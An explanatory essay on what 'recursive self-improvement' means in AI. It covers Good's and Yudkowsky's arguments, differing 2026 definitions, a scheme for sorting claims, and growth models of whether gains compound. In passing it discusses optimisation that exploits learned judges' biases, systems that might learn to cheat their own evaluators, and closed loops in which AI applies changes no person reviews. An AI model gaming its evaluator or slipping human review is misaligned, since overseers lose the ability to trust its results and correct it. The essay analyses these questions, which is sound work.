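# Recursive self-improvement in AI: telling retraining, feedback-driven fine-tuning, tool-building and agentic workflows apart

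## What recursive self-improvement means and who uses the term how

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) refers to processes in which AI systems help improve AI systems, which can then help with the next round. The idea dates from the 1960s, when it was speculation about machines nobody knew how to build. In 2026, AI companies, journalists and economists use the term for work already under way. They disagree about how much of that work AI has to do for the term to apply, and about whether progress also has to speed up.

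Two claims from 2026 show how different the things called recursive self-improvement (RSI) can be. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, left an AI agent running overnight to improve the quality and speed of another AI model, using company data. The agent ran 37 experiments, and Lütke reported a 19% gain. Fortune (2026) described the program he used, "autoresearch" by the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, as close to the old idea of self-improving AI. In September, Anthropic announced that its Claude models were leading 26% of its model research and development, by which it meant that Claude could do most of a given task from a brief instruction, under human supervision. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story about how near the companies are to RSI, reports that figure.

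Lütke's overnight run improved a different model but left the agent exactly as capable as before, because nothing in the set-up passed the gain back to the agent. At Anthropic, by contrast, Claude helps build the model that will replace it and take over the same work, so one gain could enlarge the next. Most of the argument about RSI is about whether this effect is large.

### What there is to improve

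A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with billions of stored numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are set by training, in which a program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. After training stops, the weights stay the same no matter how many questions the model answers.

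A bare model only produces text. To have it carry out tasks, developers build a scaffold, or harness, around it, consisting of prompts, tools, stored notes and control code that runs the model's commands and returns the results. An agent is a model running in such a loop, where it acts, sees the result and acts again. Any attempt at improvement also needs an evaluator to decide whether one version is better than another. The evaluator can be a person, a software test, a proof checker or a second model. Lütke's agent, for example, needed some measure of quality and speed to tell its good experiments from its bad ones.

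In an agentic workflow, an agent fixing a bug edits the program, runs the tests, reads the error message when they fail and tries again until they pass. This improves the answer without changing the model's weights. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on coding agents, retrying "is easy to mistake for learning". If the agent also writes a debugging script and saves it where later agents will load it, that is tool-building. In feedback-driven fine-tuning, developers collect thousands of attempts and train the existing model further on which ones passed. The ratings can also come from people or another AI. In retraining, developers can have agents work on the data, code and experiments for a successor model, which has its own weights.

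### From Good's machine to "seed AI"

The mathematician I. J. Good published the founding argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that beats people at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Short quotations of Good tend to leave out the premise that designing machines is an intellectual task, but the blog essay *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) restates it. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey by the economist Tom Cunningham (2026), opens with those phrases and collects the vocabulary of 28 publications from Good onwards. Most of the terms it lists are used only by the person who coined them.

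An intelligence explosion does not "unquestionably" follow from Good's premises. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 points better on some scale, the second designs one that is 5 points better than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but the series never gets more than 20 points above its start. An explosion requires a further assumption about the size of the steps or how long each takes.

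The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, could not establish its origin, but they credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, with popularising it in the 2000s and perhaps with coining it. In a 2007 book chapter, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself, and so improve itself recursively. In the longer passage that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reprints in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI yields benefits only once it has some intelligence to work with, and that true recursive self-improvement appears after it reaches general intelligence.

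Good described a machine that builds another machine, while Yudkowsky described one that rewrites itself. Present language models fit Good's description better, because their abilities are stored in weights that no one can read and edit line by line like ordinary code, and the usual way to change those weights is more training. In 2026, companies mostly describe AI working on the next AI, using "self" loosely to mean the whole family of models.

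Also in 2007, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro defined self-improving AI in much the same way as Yudkowsky. He also argued that any system that acts rationally will try to improve itself, so the analysis applies to every AI, including those not designed for self-improvement. His argument gives a reason to expect attempts at self-improvement, but not to expect them to succeed.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise in Good's argument the "proportionality thesis". It holds that increases in intelligence, or at least in some kind of it, always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers argued that there will be AI above the human level, which he called "AI+". He used the thesis to argue that if there is AI+, there will also be "AI++", which is as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. If one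 measures design capacity by how intelligent a machine the designer can produce, the thesis rules out the series of halving steps. But design problems might get harder faster than designers get smarter, and whether they do is an empirical question that definitions can't settle. In 2013, Yudkowsky came to frame the issue similarly, as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further thinking power one gets by using thinking power to build better minds.

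### Who means what in 2026

In a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that everyone uses RSI to mean feedback in which models' capabilities help improve models. People disagree about how strong the feedback must be to count as RSI.

Karpathy applies the term to any amount of help that software gives engineers in building the next model. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AI has already "been recursively self-improving", and he counted Google Search, autocomplete and coding assistants as parts of the same long speed-up. He called this "business as usual" and expected economic growth to stay on its old path. Patel disputed the growth forecast but not the term, objecting that an AI able to replace a worker outright differs from earlier tools because it is itself labour, which the economy is short of.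 Karpathy answered that computers had been doing labour for decades.

The METR note also lists Elon Musk, the forum LessWrong and a "Patel" with no first name as users of this wide sense. Musk fits well enough because, according to ABC News, he described a matter of degree in March 2026, saying that people were "getting less and less in the loop" in the improvement of his company's Grok models. But LessWrong is a poor fit, since its *Recursive Self-Improvement* entry reserves the term for a system that improves its own ability to improve itself, and contrasts this with an agent that makes only a linear succession of gains.

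Lambert's definition is much more demanding. He writes in Interconnects that RSI requires a closed loop in which models keep producing further models, that each generation must yield a bigger improvement than the last, and that no added friction may flatten the curve. Cunningham and Whitfill summarise this as feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises over time. Their summary is stricter than what Lambert wrote. He contrasts RSI with a trend that will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, so exponential growth, which adds the same percentage every year, would seem to satisfy him.

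Lambert doesn't expect even that. His own term is "lossy self-improvement", meaning that models become central to AI development while friction cancels much of the gain. In one of his examples, a researcher gets a great deal out of directing three or four agents. Some people can make use of thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think up three or four hundred worthwhile tasks a day. He expects AI managers to reach the same limit before long.

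In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark instead define RSI by human involvement. They use the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add, "We are not there yet". Their definition doesn't depend on speed, so a system that took ten years to build a slightly better successor unaided would qualify.

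Four days later Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, announced in his newsletter, *Import AI 460*, that a kind of RSI had begun at the company. This was consistent with his earlier view because he distinguishes two kinds of RSI. "Maximalist" RSI is the autonomous design of a successor, to which he gives a 60% chance by the end of 2028. "Prosaic" RSI is a compounding increase in the productivity of AI labs. He thinks this second kind has started, though he calls the evidence suggestive and not conclusive. Readers who saw only one of the two texts could reach opposite conclusions about whether RSI had begun at Anthropic.

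Headlines quickly lose this distinction. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Anthropic's "early signs" of AI helping to speed up AI research and said this process is known as recursive self-improvement, using the term in its wide sense. The newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as also writing of "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. The contrast with Anthropic's "not there yet" may reflect only a difference in definition, rather than a disagreement about how good the models are.

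One example helps compare these uses of the term. In mid-2026 Claude wrote most of the code that Anthropic merged, while people still chose the research problems and judged the results.

| What RSI has to be | Who uses it so | Anthropic in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any feedback from AI to its own development | Karpathy, Musk | RSI, and so was the use of autocomplete |
| A compounding speed-up of the lab ("prosaic") | Clark | Begun, according to Clark; a count of code cannot show that the speed-up compounds |
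| A closed loop with growing gains and no loss to friction | Lambert | Not RSI, if the frictions he describes are real |
| A successor designed with no human help ("maximalist") | Favaro and Clark | Not RSI |

Some definitions also include the outcome. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a policy project, defines RSI as a process in which an AI improves itself and uses the improved version to improve further, "creating a compounding feedback loop". This is a reasonable description of what worries people, but someone who adopts it cannot cite RSI as evidence that gains will compound, because they must first show that gains compound before calling the process RSI.

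### Four things the term runs together

Cunningham and eight other economists use "recursive self-improvement" in the title of their September 2026 paper but chose not to use it as a technical term. They point out that the loosest definition covers almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Favaro and Clark's definition requires full automation, while other writers care mainly about acceleration and don't require full automation. The economists instead ask whether AI progress shows *self-sustaining acceleration*, which they distinguish from three related ideas.

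A *feedback loop* exists when a system's output later becomes an input to it. Engineers design computer chips on computers, so chips have had a feedback loop for decades. AI has had them for a long time too. Such loops can be weak, so showing that one exists proves very little.

*R&D automatability* means that AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company in that position might still employ researchers, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly. Ajeya Cotra, whose milestones Cunningham includes in his survey, distinguishes three levels of automation: "adequacy", when AI can just barely keep a sector producing with every human gone; "parity", when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people; and "supremacy", when removing the people would raise productivity. A claim that AI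 can "do AI research by itself" could therefore describe a laboratory that could barely function without its staff or one that would be more productive without them.

Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI alone to be enough to speed up AI progress while outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, do not grow. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI models can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months, down from seven. Over the same years, the companies also hired more people and bought far more computing power, so the figure alone does not show how much of this acceleration would remain if those inputs stopped growing. The economists' rough calculation, which uses a condition on the combined strength of the feedback loops, suggests that the loops were still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026 but were getting stronger.

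Automatability and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. AI might replace every researcher in a laboratory, and progress might still slow because new ideas get harder to find or experiments have to wait for computers. Good's argument, as noted above, does not address this possibility, and Cunningham and colleagues quote him as an example of that omission. Conversely, progress might accelerate in a laboratory with a fixed human staff because each new model makes its researchers much more productive, even though they remain indispensable.

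The economists define an *intelligence explosion* as an extreme case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Suppose capability doubles in a year and the growth rate doubles with it. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three, and infinitely many doublings fit within two years. Now suppose instead that each doubling adds only one percentage point to the growth rate, taking it from 10% to 11%, then to 12%. Progress accelerates for ever, but capability is still finite on any given date. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones drew the same distinction for economic growth in 2019, calling growth that merely accelerates "Type I" and growth that reaches infinity "Type II". No real quantity reaches infinity, so a Type II curve can only describe a period before some limit takes effect. Good used his own phrase more loosely, to mean that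 machines would leave human intelligence far behind, which would happen under either type of growth.

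## How to sort a claim of self-improvement

Because people use "recursive self-improvement" for such different things, a reader who meets the phrase does better to find out what happened before deciding what to call it. Five questions, taken in this order, cover most cases:

1. What changes: an output, the scaffold, the weights, or the recipe for the next model?
2. Does the change persist?
3. What evaluator says that the new version is better?
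4. Who proposes the change, who approves it and who runs it?
5. Does the changed part carry out the next round of improvement?

"Recipe" here means the data, code and settings from which developers train a successor model.

### What changes, and for how long

The same failure can lead to changes in different parts of a system. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. An expert can correct the motion and train the robot's controller on the correction, which changes weights. The robot can also save a recovery routine that worked once and reuse it, which changes the scaffold. Both changes improve the robot's grasping. If the robot keeps choosing the wrong kind of repair, the fault lies in the procedure that selects attempts to learn from, scores them and changes the robot accordingly. Fixing that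 procedure improves how the robot learns to grasp.

In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent built on a language model as A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. They treat the temporary state of a task, such as the current plan and the conversation so far, as a separate variable, X, which the agent usually discards when the task ends. They define self-improvement as a lasting update to θ or Σ that results from the agent's own activity. An agent that works out how a program's files fit together and uses this for the next hour has changed only X, so it doesn't meet the definition.

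The question about persistence needs its own answer, because knowing whether a system changed its weights doesn't establish whether the change lasts. In test-time training, a system trains its weights briefly on the question in front of it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes these updates as lasting for a session. Saved skills and other changes to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely.

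The opposite mistake is to treat any lasting change as an improvement in the agent. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that keeping a revised piece of work does not amount to improving the agent. A bug fix can stay in a program for ten years without changing the agent that wrote it. The agent has improved only if the change affects how it carries out later tasks.

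### What says that it is better

Improvement is always relative to some measure, and some measures are much easier to game than others. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators on four levels.

They put formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, at the top. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so an AI can try millions of proofs without keeping an invalid one. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so if someone formalised the wrong statement, the checker will still accept a correct proof of it.

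Tests, compilers and benchmarks come next. They give definite but incomplete results. For example, a sorting routine that passes three tests may sort every list correctly or just return three memorised answers.

The level below consists of learned judges, which are either language models told to grade answers or reward models trained to predict people's ratings. Chen and colleagues cite about 80% agreement between model judges and people, but also known biases, including a preference for longer answers and for the judge's own output. A search for high scores tends to exploit such biases, so if it goes on long enough, the scores keep rising while the quality falls.

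The model's assessment of itself ranks lowest. This can be a stated confidence or just the model giving the same answer several times. The same weights produce both a mistake and the assessment of it. Training on this signal rewards mistakes most when the model is confident in them.

Chen and colleagues find that demonstrated gains follow this order. In two of the strongest cases, Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model writes and rewrites programs while an automatic scorer selects which to keep. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions this way. For the bottom of the ranking, the survey cites the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of change between rounds fell by 55%. When the researchers added one verification step in the third round, the models began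 to make progress again.

The paper calls the ordering "a qualitative pattern" and "not a measured law". This caution is justified because proof checkers and tests exist mostly in mathematics and programming, where it is also easy to make many attempts, so part of the larger gains may come from the number of attempts. The Mirror Loop result is better evidence than the comparison across fields, because the experiment varied whether a check was added.

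Even a reliable evaluator does not guarantee that gains will continue. The survey describes a study by Lin in which a model trained on programming problems with a true pass-or-fail reward. Its success rate climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to nearly zero. A weak evaluator is still a reason to doubt a claimed gain.

An evaluation also depends on what the evaluator can see. In ResearchArena, another study in the survey, coding agents carried out research projects and wrote them up. Automated reviewers that saw only the manuscripts gave the best agent's papers about the average score of human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviews that also examined the code and data showed that this score was too generous.

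### Who proposes, approves and runs it

Suppose an agent suggests forty changes to its own prompt, a test program scores them, and an engineer decides which ones go live. "The AI improved its own prompt" and "an engineer improved the prompt with AI help" are both fair descriptions of this. Choosing between them requires knowing who did which job. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), another survey, lists three jobs: proposing a change, applying it and validating it.

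Chen and colleagues grade systems only by how changes are validated. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews every change. With a "human on the loop", an automatic signal selects the improvements, while people audit the results and control what goes into use. In a "closed loop", the system applies changes that nobody has reviewed. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall into the middle grade, although many of their methods have names beginning with "self-".

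### Whether the changed part does the next round

Suppose that Lütke's agent, which improved another model overnight, did the same every night for a year. The other model might end up far better, but the agent would be no better at finding the next improvement, so the process would be repetitive without being recursive. It would become recursive if the improved model took over the agent's job each morning, because each gain would then change the model that carries out the next round and could affect the size of the next gain.

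*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* expresses this as xₜ₊₁ = Impₜ(xₜ), where xₜ is the whole system at step t and Impₜ is the mechanism that improves it. If the mechanism lies outside the system, the same Imp makes the improvement in every round. If it is part of the system, the first round can turn Imp₀ into Imp₁, which then carries out the second round. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses the same test, which is whether a lasting change "changes how the next improvement is produced".

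A yes to this question does not mean that the next gain will be larger, because the new improver may be no better than the old one at making improvements. Liu and colleagues tested this on AIDE², a system in which an outer agent repeatedly rewrites an inner research agent. They put a research agent that the process had discovered in the outer role and compared it with the original outer agent from the same starting point. After three runs of 50 steps each, the two ended at scores of about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was the better improver.

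A similar comparison on another system, MetaRSI-v1, did find a difference. In the second round, an updated improver gained 7.2 points, while the old one gained 4.9. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The recursion was therefore real and useful, but the gains shrank from round to round in both cases.

Luo and colleagues accordingly set a higher standard. What a system keeps from earlier improvements must make its next revision better, and the improver must then use that gain to help produce its own next improvement. They found no robot study that isolates such a gain. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly grades evidence by separating three findings: the robot performs better, later rounds use the revised process, and the revised process is better at producing improvements.

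Philipp Schmid, whose essay on coding agents is cited in the previous section, thinks recursion also requires the system to make its own evaluator stricter without learning to cheat it. He says no public system does this yet. Hyperagents can rewrite both an agent and the code that creates new agents, but it cannot change the scoring. It seems to meet the definition of recursion in *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents*, while Schmid says it comes close. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria, and call improvement measured by a fixed outside evaluator "bounded self-refinement".

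Schmid's condition seems too strong for deciding whether one gain makes the next one easier. A proof checker can stay the same for decades while the theorems get harder. A fixed benchmark does run out, since a system that passes every task can't score any higher. This limits how long recursion can continue under one evaluator, but recursion may already have occurred by then.

### The published schemes

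Each of the surveys from 2026 covers some of the five questions well, but none covers all five well enough to sort every claim.

Chen and colleagues combine their three grades of human review with four things a system can improve: its behaviour in use, its behaviour through training, its evaluator, or the research process itself. The four categories hold 393, 340, 318 and 139 papers, and the remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. Chen and colleagues mention two omissions. Their scheme takes the objective as given, so a system that keeps getting better at something no longer worth doing looks like a success. The scheme also places a system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator, then its research methods in three separate categories, without recording that this was one continuous development.

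The categories are also hard to use for sorting claims. The category for behaviour in use includes both redrafted answers, which don't persist, and saved skills, which accumulate. A chatbot tuned on human ratings doesn't fit well in any category, because the training category is meant for systems that generate their own data, rewards or teaching signals.

Ren and colleagues' division into weights and scaffold is simpler, and it also covers persistence because it excludes the temporary state of a task. It leaves out who approves an update. It also follows a single agent through time, so it fits poorly when a laboratory's staff train a successor model from scratch with some help from the old one. Their distinction between two kinds of skill is more useful here. "Object-level" skills act on the task, like a script that collects error logs, while "meta-level" skills act on the agent, for example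 by writing it a new tool or changing its prompt.

In September, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) published a survey with the same main title as Chen's, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They organise the field around two goals, the automated design of AI infrastructure and the repair and optimisation of existing systems. They acknowledge that the goals overlap. An agent that repairs faulty code for training the next model, for example, serves both. A project's goal therefore doesn't identify the process it uses. The survey also compares methods by what the update changes, what feedback guides it, what later versions inherit, and what remains under outside control. These four headings are closer to the five questions than the goals are. Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that nobody has yet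 shown reliable acceleration.

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* comes closest to the five questions. It has five levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars:

- Level 1: people make every change.
- Level 2: the system suggests changes, and people validate and apply them.
- Level 3: the system does all of this itself, but with a fixed improvement mechanism.
- Level 4: it can also rewrite that mechanism, within a limited domain.
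- Level 5: it can do so across broad and changing domains.

A single ladder combines the answers to separate questions into one level, even when those answers don't rise together. An agent that rewrites its own improvement mechanism but needs an engineer to approve each change doesn't fit naturally at any level. A laboratory whose staff approve everything stays at level 2 whether AI makes its research 5% faster or five times faster, and much of the argument about present-day AI companies is about the size of that speedup.

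The five questions don't fully cover improvements to the environment in which an agent practises. Liu and colleagues treat that environment as a separate thing that can improve, but here a harder set of practice tasks fits only loosely under "recipe".

### What the "self" includes

Whether the changed part carries out the next round depends on what counts as the system. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes "easy" RSI, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, from "hard" RSI, in which an AI produces a more efficient version of itself with the same memories and goals, by some means other than adjusting its weights. The post *recursive self improvement is three different things* treats better scaffolding around an unchanged model as improvement "of systems, not of minds". So the "self" can be a model, an agent, or a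 whole laboratory with its staff and computers.

The writer Eryk Salvaggio thinks this vagueness hides a real obstacle. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he argues that something has to generate a signal about what is better, and something has to change that signal as the work progresses. A model can't currently produce signals of the same quality across all the layers of its own architecture. Running many agents doesn't solve the problem, because they are copies with the same training and add little variety. Salvaggio compares such a closed loop to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker. He also cites a study in which agents attempted unpublished research questions and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

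This is a strong objection to a model improving in isolation, and the ranking of evaluators supports it. It is much weaker against a laboratory, where people choose new directions, write tests and bring in fresh data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, takes this wider view, in which recursive improvement can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers together and need not mean one AI rewriting itself. It requires anyone claiming autonomous improvement to specify how much people are involved, and where. This wide boundary is acceptable, since Good's machine also built a different machine.

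But the wider the boundary, the easier the claim is to satisfy. A laboratory can improve itself without any AI, by hiring good researchers who then attract better ones. A claim about a laboratory must therefore also include what keeps arriving from outside, such as new staff, chips and money. The boundary must also stay the same throughout the argument. Even if a company and its models together improve faster every year, the models might not keep improving without the staff.

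### Six claims

The table applies the five questions to six short claims. The cases of AlphaEvolve and the Chinese language model Kimi K3 come from Schmid's essay. The last claim comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026).

| Claim | What changes, and does it last? | Evaluator | Who decides? | Does the changed part do the next round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The assistant improved its essay over five drafts" | The essay; the assistant stays the same | The model's own opinion | The user, who keeps or rejects the essay | No |
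| "Our chatbot gets better with your ratings" | The weights, until the next update | Users, often through a reward model | The developers | No, the developers' training program does |
| "The agent wrote itself a debugging script" | The scaffold, for as long as later agents load the script | Tests, if there are any | Often the agent alone | Only if agents use the script to improve agents |
| "An agent raised Kimi K3's score in 17 hours" | The scaffold around K3; the edits remain | A benchmark of 89 tasks | The agent, within a set-up that people chose | Not shown |
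| "AlphaEvolve sped up code that trains Gemini" | The recipe for later models | An automatic scorer | Google's engineers | Only if a model trained with that code later runs AlphaEvolve |
| "GPT-5.3-Codex was instrumental in creating itself" | The training run and the scaffold | Tests and staff judgement | OpenAI's staff | Partly: early versions helped with later ones |

The assistant will start its next essay no better at writing, so the five drafts don't count as learning, though they can look like it. The chatbot doesn't learn during the conversation either. The ratings go to the developers, who use them to train it later. They may repeat this every month, and the chatbot may well improve each time, but it has no part in running the training. A feedback loop could still exist if a better chatbot attracts more users and therefore more ratings. That loop would depend on the company's customers,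 and the ratings would measure what pleases them.

In Ren and colleagues' terms, the debugging script is an object-level skill when agents use it to debug a customer's website, and part of an improvement loop when agents use it to debug the code they themselves run on. The words "wrote itself" are therefore not enough to call it recursive. The script is still more than another retry, even if no weights change, because it may help with hundreds of later tasks.

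Kimi K3 went from completing 69 tasks to 79, for about $50 of computing, because an agent gave it better handling of retries, loops and running processes. None of the gain came from the model's weights, though it would be easy to conclude that the model itself had improved. Schmid notes that the report doesn't show whether the improved system was any better at finding its next change.

The AlphaEvolve claim is easy to exaggerate. The 23% speed-up that Schmid reports applies to one kernel, a small program that does a particular calculation on the chips, and training a model involves much more than that. The case still differs from ordinary programming, because faster training code can benefit every later model.

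The announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex is the hardest of the six to sort. OpenAI describes staff using early versions of the model to debug the training run, manage deployment and diagnose test results. Engineers also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to adapt the scaffold. A headline in The Hans India, an Indian newspaper, called the model "a Self-Improving AI", which suggests that it rewrites itself. The claim is reasonable if "itself" includes unfinished versions of the model, the finished one and the product around them. In that sense, it describes retraining with AI help, together with some tool-building.

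OpenAI's account does not establish how much early versions of the new model helped to develop it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the new model scored 77.3%, against 64.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 56.8%, against 56.4%. These figures compare two finished models, so they don't isolate what the early versions contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have needed to train the model again without their help.

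## How to test whether gains compound

Gains can compound when the changed part of a system carries out the next round of improvement, as early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex partly did. How much the system improves depends on the size of each gain relative to the last and how long each one takes.

### Rounds of improvement

Suppose the first round gains 10 points on some scale, and each later gain is r times the one before.

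With r = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, like the halving steps in the objection to Good's argument. Their total approaches 20 points but never passes it. For any r between 0 and 1, the limit is the first gain divided by 1 − r, so the limit is 100 points when r = 0.9. With r = 1, every round gains 10 points, and the total rises for as long as the rounds continue. With r = 1.2, the tenth round gains about 52 points, and the total after ten rounds is about 260.

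Real systems can do much worse than r = 0.5. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined how 114 studies of self-improving AI tested their claims. One of the systems, ECG-RSI, gained 13.07 points on outside benchmarks in its first round, 3.01 in its second and 0.38 in its third. If the ratio stayed that low, a fourth round would hardly be worth running.

Gains can shrink without their total approaching a limit, though, because r can change. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) considers a case where each gain equals the first gain divided by the round number. If the first gain is 10 points, the next three are 5, 3.3 and 2.5, and the total eventually passes any level. But it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 100 points, so the absence of a limit may matter little in practice.

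Counting rounds also ignores how long each round takes. If each gain is 1.2 times the last but each round takes 1.5 times as long, progress per month falls by a fifth every round. Rounds can also get shorter. Ord recounts an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and so double their own working speed. Each round doubles speed again but takes half as long as the one before.

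### Growth in continuous time

Economists usually avoid this problem by modelling the rate of progress directly. Let A be the level of a technology, starting at 1, and suppose that its rate of progress is A raised to some power E:

dA/dt = A^E

At the start, A grows at a rate of 100% a year whatever E is. Afterwards the three cases separate:

| Years | A when E = 0.5 | A when E = 1 | A when E = 1.2 |
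|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 12.25 | 148 | infinite |

With E = 1, A grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. With E = 1.2, the percentage rate rises as A rises, and the solution, A = (1 − t/5)^(−5), reaches infinity at t = 5.

With E = 0.5, A = (1 + t/2)². After 18 years the growth rate has fallen to 10% a year, but A has reached 100 and is still rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this case "fizzling out", which is easy to misread as stopping. No value of E puts a ceiling on A. Even with E = −1, A grows for ever, as the square root of 1 + 2t. A ceiling requires a different equation, in which progress falls to zero at some level of A. The difference between slowing growth and a ceiling matters a great deal for predicting whether AI will ever reach a certain capability, because a ceiling may prevent AI from reaching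 it, rather than just delay it.

In the first row of the table, after one year, A has more than doubled in both the slowing case (2.25) and the explosive case (3.1). Nobody measures AI capability very precisely, so measurement error could easily hide the difference between them.

The infinity at t = 5 is an artefact of treating feedback as instantaneous. Ord calls the time one trip round the loop takes the *generation time*, and proves that A can't reach infinity by any finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Suppose each generation adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the levels are 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is far faster than exponential growth, but if every generation takes at least three months, at most twenty fit into five years, so the level is still finite at the end. Ord therefore thinks that an explosive feedback loop normally produces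 growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time, which the standard equation doesn't allow for.

### What makes the next improvement easier or harder

E summarises everything that affects the next improvement. To work out what it contains, Cunningham and colleagues start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. They define A as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700, so A had risen 700-fold on that measure.

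In the Jones model, the rate of improvement depends on research labour, L, and on the efficiency already achieved:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Both exponents on the right are *elasticities*, meaning that each gives the percentage change in the rate of improvement when its input rises by 1%. The exponent λ is at most 1, because two researchers working in parallel may duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as the easiest ones are used up.

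Suppose β = 0.4, so that the elasticity with respect to A is 0.6. When A doubles, researchers find about 52% more improvement per year. But A is now twice as large, so its percentage growth rate falls by about 24%. This effect of efficiency on further improvement is the *direct loop*. Economists have found this elasticity to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which is why steady growth there has required more and more researchers.

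AI adds a second route. Better algorithms give a more capable model from the same training compute, and the more capable model helps find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the *core loop*, and they measure its strength by multiplying the elasticities along it. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capabilities raises the rate of improvement by 0.5%, then the whole loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They then add the two loops:

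E = direct loop + core loop

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that this total exceeds 1 while staff, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. In the example, the total is 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, so growth still slows, but less than it would without AI. If capabilities responded twice as strongly to efficiency, the core loop's strength would be 0.5, the total would be 1.1, and growth would accelerate.

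A laboratory that reports a real contribution from AI has shown only that the core loop's strength is above zero. Measuring that strength is harder, and the economists consider the effect of capabilities on research the most uncertain number in their model.

Ord objects that when models of this family measure AI by its computational efficiency, an explosion in A means an enormous supply of AI labour at a given level of ability, not necessarily more intelligent AI. He regards the result as something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on raising their own intelligence, but he points out that the models leave out the intelligence explosion itself.

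### Why a loop weakens

The table above holds E constant forever, but E is unlikely to stay constant in a real loop. A total of 1.1 this year means only that growth is accelerating this year. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of development far more than with others. They call the likely result a *growth spurt*, a period of acceleration that ends when the parts AI helps less start to limit the whole.

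Suppose that training a model requires two processes, and that the compute costs of the two add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the processes, overall efficiency follows the formula

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Let both start at 1. Each process then uses one unit of compute, so the total is two units and A = 0.5. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, total compute falls to 1.1 units and A rises to 0.91, an 82% improvement. Another tenfold gain in the second process lowers the total to 1.01 units and raises A to 0.99, an improvement of only 9%. Even if the second process needed no compute, A would only reach 1, twice its starting value. Further progress then depends on whether AI can improve the first process too.

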